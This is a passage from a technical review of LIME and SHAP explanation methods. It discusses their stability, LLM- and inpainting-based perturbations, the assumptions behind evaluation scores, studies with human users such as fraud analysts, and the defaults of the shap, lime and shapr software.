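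Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of one of three equally wide ranges before passing it to the same forest. The forest's accuracy barely changed, and its predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the 120 people. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by 59 times its usual variation between runs, and LIME's by about three times. With five or more ranges, LIME's change was no larger than its variation between runs. The top three features typically stayed the same for both methods.

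This does not necessarily make LIME more reliable. Rounding a 22-year-old's age to 29 changes the input, and local accuracy requires Shapley values to account for any resulting change in the prediction. A surrogate can account for that change in its intercept and keep the same slopes. Patel offers this as one possible explanation but could not separate it from others.

Other recent studies also favour SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME for random forests and support vector machines, and both more stable than random attributions. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that LIME had lower stability scores than SHAP on business datasets. LIME's scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the dataset and model.

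*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports the opposite ranking. It covers 32 datasets and measures how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input. Among models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 90% to 95%, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP on predictions that all the models got right. The settings may explain much of this difference. Both methods had only 200 queries per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average, so Kernel SHAP's values must have been noisy. LIME's kernel was so narrow that its ridge penalty probably pushed most coefficients towards zero, where they can't change much.

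A surrogate can also be stable without fitting the black box well. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the coefficients of LIME's usual linear surrogate were almost identical between runs, with similarity scores often close to 1. But on three of their datasets, including one about wine, every surrogate they tested explained less than 70% of the variation in the black box's output.

### Realistic changes to text and images

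To explain a prediction, LIME deletes random words from a text or fills regions of an image with their average colour. The results are often unlike anything in the training data. For example, "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". Explanations that rely on such inputs can misrepresent how a model behaves on real data, and a model can be deliberately designed to make this happen.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the deleted words instead of leaving gaps. For each text, it creates 20 masking patterns, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fills in the masked words without changing the others. It then fits LIME's linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs for the 20 new texts.

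The method was tested on 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly: 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts, and 50 ungrammatical sentences. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
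| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest score on all three, but LIME's scores are suspicious. A score of 0.255 is much worse than chance, and reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. The cause may be a sign error. By default, LIME's public code explains class 1, which in the standard labelling means "acceptable" for the sentences and "normal" for the posts, but the test contained no acceptable sentences or normal posts. For film reviews, class 1 means "positive", which was the right class for half the texts, and LIME scored about 0.5. If this is what happened, the table provides little evidence about the harm done by deleting words.

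Filling the gaps in context moves the surrogate from independent towards conditional sampling, because the new words depend on the ones that remain. But LIME-LLM departs from the plain conditional distribution, because the language model must preserve the predicted label in half of the texts and push the other half towards a different one. In the second half, the method also tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The prediction often changes when those words are missing, so the surrogate gives them large coefficients. Part of the agreement with people could therefore come from this choice of masks rather than from the classifier.

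The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1, the score for film reviews fell to 0.578, below Integrated Gradients. Mihaila and colleagues found that LLiMe, which lets a language model paraphrase freely, produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because of safety filters.

For images, *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses a neural network called LaMa to fill the hidden regions with plausible content. Its method, LILI, otherwise follows LIME. The paper compares 50,000 altered images with 10,000 real ones, using a standard distance between the image features that a classifier extracts. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G, an earlier method that fills regions with an older generative network, so using a generative network does not by itself make the inputs realistic.

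The explanations were tested by cropping 100 images to the regions each method marked as important and checking whether the classifier still recognised the object. Smaller crops and higher probabilities for the object lower the score, and lower is better. LILI's best version averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63, a difference equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This difference is modest compared with the variation between images, and the best version was one of four tried on the same 100 images, though all four beat LIME on average. LILI's rankings were slightly less stable between runs (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 means full agreement), and an explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for LIME.

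LILI also shows a difficulty with conditional sampling. In a photograph of rose hips, the hidden region did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa used the visible edges to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence hardly fell, so the region would have seemed unimportant. Similarly, in tabular data, a feature that the others can predict receives less credit when we condition on correlated features. Lindl and colleagues solve the problem in images by widening the hidden region by a few pixels to cover the edges. LaMa also produces only one filling for each mask, whereas a conditional expectation would average over many.

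### What the scores assume

A deletion score tests an explanation by replacing its top-ranked features, and the result depends on the replacement values. For f = x1·x2 at (2, 1), with a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2, three reasonable tests each support a different explanation.

| Change made to one feature | Effect for x1 | Effect for x2 | Explanation with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
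| Replace it with its average | −2 | −2 | Marginal Shapley values: 0.6, 0.6 |
| Redraw it given the other feature | −1.2 | +1.2 | Conditional Shapley values: 1.8, −0.6 |
| Increase it by 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | Slopes at x*: 1, 2 |

Evaluation scores that replace features with their averages ignore correlations, so they favour explanation methods that do the same. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* tests feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and reports how much the output changes. One of the paper's scores also replaces features and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. On predictions that all the models got right, ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on this score, depending on the models' accuracy, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. The paper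 suggests that ablation scores so highly because the method and the score use similar changes. On a second score, which replaces features cumulatively in order of importance, the three methods were nearly equal.

Deletion scores are also easy to misread. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a "fidelity" of 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP after removing a neural network's top three features. The score seems to measure how much the predictions stay the same, so SHAP's lower score is better because it means the features SHAP ranked highest mattered more to the network. For an XGBoost model, both methods scored about 0.62 whether 3 or 82 features were removed, so the test did not show which method was better.

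For surrogates, fidelity usually means how closely the surrogate matches the black box at sampled points. This favours surrogates fitted to points from the same distribution as the test points and, as in the tests of ABLE, small neighbourhoods. In Patel's experiment, LIME's median fit was 0.545 with the original numeric values and about 0.62 with binned values, but the better fit does not make the binned explanation more useful to someone who wants slopes.

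Shapley values have no comparable score. In all 3,240 of Patel's explanations, Kernel SHAP's attributions summed to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, to within about 10⁻¹⁶. The algorithm enforces this equality, so the match is not evidence that the attributions divide the gap correctly among the features.

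## Studies with people and defaults in software

None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps anyone do a task. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they also tested it on people, using classifiers they knew were flawed.

### Spotting flaws and dividing credit

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform chose between two classifiers that sorted texts as Christian or atheist. The researchers trained one on newsgroup posts that included headers and author names, which often reveal the answer, and the other on posts with many of these clues removed. The first classifier did better on test posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations for a few posts, with a few important words highlighted, and picked the classifier they expected to do better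 in the real world. Workers were good at this, and better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the first classifier without them. About 11 minutes of work over three rounds produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

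Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky, and its other eight predictions were correct. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same photographs, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

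The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The repeated questions may have made some students suspicious, though that probably doesn't account for the whole change. A bigger limitation is that both flaws were obvious once highlighted. It is easy to see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but much harder to recognise a suspicious coefficient for density in a table of wines.

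In 2017 Lundberg and Lee tested whether explanation methods produce the same explanations as people. In their first task, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second task, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, which was $1 for each correct answer by the top scorer. Fifty-two workers divided the money among the men. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that compares x* with a reference input.

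Shapley values give each symptom 1 point, and give the men $3, $2 and $0. LIME's coefficients for the symptoms depend on its kernel. If each missing symptom multiplies an input's weight by a, the coefficient of either symptom is (5a − 3)/(1 + a). This is 1 with equal weights, about 0.13 with the default kernel for tables (a width of 0.75√2 for two features), and close to −3 with a very narrow kernel. The negative coefficient is right for someone who wants to know what happens if the cough goes away, because the score then rises from 2 to 5. But Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide a total, which favours methods that satisfy local accuracy. Their tasks also cannot distinguish the conditional expectation from the marginal one, because a missing symptom has only one possible value.

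### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts judge payments to an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. The model was a random forest variant that used 111 features, and its predictions for all of these payments were uncertain. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well.

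The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, and each listed six features in the same format. TreeInterpreter credits features in the order each tree uses them, so it resembles the break-down method with the order set by the tree.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
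| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three explainers, nor between any of them and the score alone. Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The stages also came in a fixed order, so the effect of extra information can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue.

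The analysts found LIME less helpful than the other two for making quick decisions. Jesus and colleagues suggest this was because its explanations varied so little. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, while TreeSHAP used 89, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. If the study used the default kernel, roughly this result would be expected mathematically. With so many features, default LIME mostly reports each feature's average effect over the whole dataset, so the same few features will have the largest effects for almost everyone.

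Pairs of analysts also reached the same decision most often with LIME, 84.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% with TreeSHAP. These percentages are consistent with only 13 shared payments per explainer, which is too few to support a conclusion.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated users instead of people to compare the same methods. It scored how well the features in an explanation matched those that analysts consider important. For fraudulent payments, LIME scored 2.05, TreeSHAP 2.15 and TreeInterpreter 2.21, but the 90% intervals overlap. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) again used three professional analysts, with the same three explainers. One of its hypotheses was that explanations from an ad hoc method would be worse than genuine ones. Testing this is useful because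 people may respond to any plausible list of features.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested whether the choice of average matters to the people who read the explanations. The researchers, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight kinds of Shapley value with one another and with no explanation. They did not test LIME or any similar local surrogate.

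Thirty-seven participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also inspect the raw data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The kind of explanation varied at random, and participants did not know which they were seeing.

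The table gives odds ratios from regressions that adjust for the participant, the dataset and the difficulty of the case. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, a ratio of 1 means the same as the average over all the explanations.

| Variant | Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
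| Mean baseline | Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | The data, drawn jointly | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | The data, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Data weighted by proximity | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
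| Filtered conditional | Cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. For the conditional variant, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 61% to 77%. The model's mistakes had a much larger effect than the explanations. An increase of one unit in the study's measure of the score's error cut the odds of a correct decision to about a fifth, which suggests that participants relied heavily on the score. The professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants.

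Conditional explanations raised confidence the most. If people made 40% of their decisions with strong confidence when they had no explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%. The marginal and uniform variants hardly differed from no explanation, so the paper's claim that explanations consistently increased confidence is too strong.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. The results are consistent with this, but people could also become more confident without becoming more accurate because they had been too cautious before. A direct test would compare how often people follow a wrong score with and without an explanation.

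Participants rated the joint-marginal explanations clearest. Their lead over the average explanation is unlikely to be due to chance, but judging by the standard errors, their lead over the marginal and conditional explanations could be due to chance. Default LIME also samples each feature separately, but it reports different quantities, so this result does not show that people would find LIME clear.

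The conditional variant was only a rough approximation. It weighted 100 background cases by proximity, which can give values far from the conditional ones if the weights fall slowly with distance. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the researchers also trained a neural network to predict each kind of Shapley value. The networks identified the correct top feature 80% of the time for the marginal variant, 63% for the conditional and 53% for the counterfactual. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between variants to their definitions rather than to approximation errors. That is doubtful for the conditional and counterfactual variants, which had the least accurate networks and also raised confidence the most.

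### Scores that did not predict the ratings

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also scored the explanations without using people's answers. Concentration measures how much of the attribution falls on a few features. Stability measures how little the attributions change after a small change to the input, relative to the change in the prediction. Contrast measures how much they differ between cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The deletion score tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls as the top-ranked features are removed, and the insertion score tracks how quickly it rises as they are restored.

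The first three columns give average ranks among the eight variants, where 1 is best. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

| Variant | Concentration | Stability | Contrast | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 2.81 | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
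| Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

Participants found the two variants with the best insertion scores, filtered conditional and zero baseline, the most confusing. The variant they found clearest tied for the worst insertion score. In a regression on individual cases that adjusted for difficulty and experience, none of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

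More concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues take as evidence against the belief that simpler explanations are easier to understand. But participants saw four bars in every variant. Concentration changed only the relative lengths of the bars, so the study provides little evidence about whether showing fewer features helps.

### What the software computes

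Most users accept the average their software computes rather than choosing among eight. In the Python library shap, that average depends on which explainer they call and what data they supply.

The SHAP documentation describes Kernel SHAP as replacing missing features with their values in a background dataset, which gives the marginal expectation. For larger problems, it suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the data by clustering. These shortcuts can change the answer. For example, replacing the free features with their means changes the answer for x1·x2.

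Since version 0.47, Kernel SHAP has also selected ten features by default. With the 11 wine measurements, at least one therefore gets zero even if it contributes to the prediction. The attributions must still add up to the same gap, so its share goes to the other ten. Anyone who wants the full set of Shapley values has to change this setting. The default number of model evaluations, 2,048 plus twice the number of features, is enough to cover every subset when there are at most 11 features.

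Sampling can also affect the explanation. SHAP's main interface, the Explainer class, picks an algorithm to suit the model and the method of hiding features. For tables, the standard method of hiding features averages over at most 100 background rows by default, according to SHAP's documentation. In the two-feature example, a random sample of 100 rows gives marginal Shapley values with a standard error of about 0.09, against true values of 0.6. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the library has logged a message when it reduces a user's background data, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). A separate sampling explainer, which assumes independent features according to SHAP's documentation, suits larger background sets.

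Gnasso writes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal expectation by default, but according to SHAP's documentation, they do so only if the user supplies background data. Otherwise the program follows the branches of each tree and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each one. This path-dependent average captures some correlations and misses others.

Suppose a tree predicts 1 if two yes/no features, x1 and x2, are both "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each feature is "yes" half the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. When both are "yes", each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.275, whether marginal or conditional. But if the tree checks x1 first, the path-dependent method gives x1 0.475 and x2 only 0.075. When only x1 is known, the method estimates from the training counts that x2 is probably "yes" too. When only x2 is known, it still treats x1 as equally likely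 to be "yes" or "no". A tree that checked x2 first would make the same predictions but swap the two attributions.

The units can also change without the user asking. For an XGBoost classifier, TreeSHAP explains the log odds by default. A user who wants attributions in probabilities has to use the marginal method, because the path-dependent method doesn't support probabilities.

Other packages make different assumptions:

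| Software | What it computes | Values for features not held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| shap, Kernel SHAP | Shapley values for ten selected features | Background rows |
| shap, TreeSHAP with background data | Shapley values | Background rows |
| shap, TreeSHAP without background data | Shapley values | Training counts along the tree's branches |
| lime, for numeric tables | Coefficients for bins | Each feature drawn separately from quartile bins |
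| shapr | Conditional Shapley values | Estimated distribution given the fixed features |

The entry for lime follows Garreau and von Luxburg's account of its public code. Asashiba and colleagues note that the R package shapr estimates Shapley values from conditional expectations. It offers several estimators, so an analyst who reports using shapr also needs to say which one. Naming the method is even more important with DALEX and iml, R packages that each implement many explanation methods. A reader who knows only the package name can't tell whether the numbers are slopes or contributions, or which distribution they are based on.
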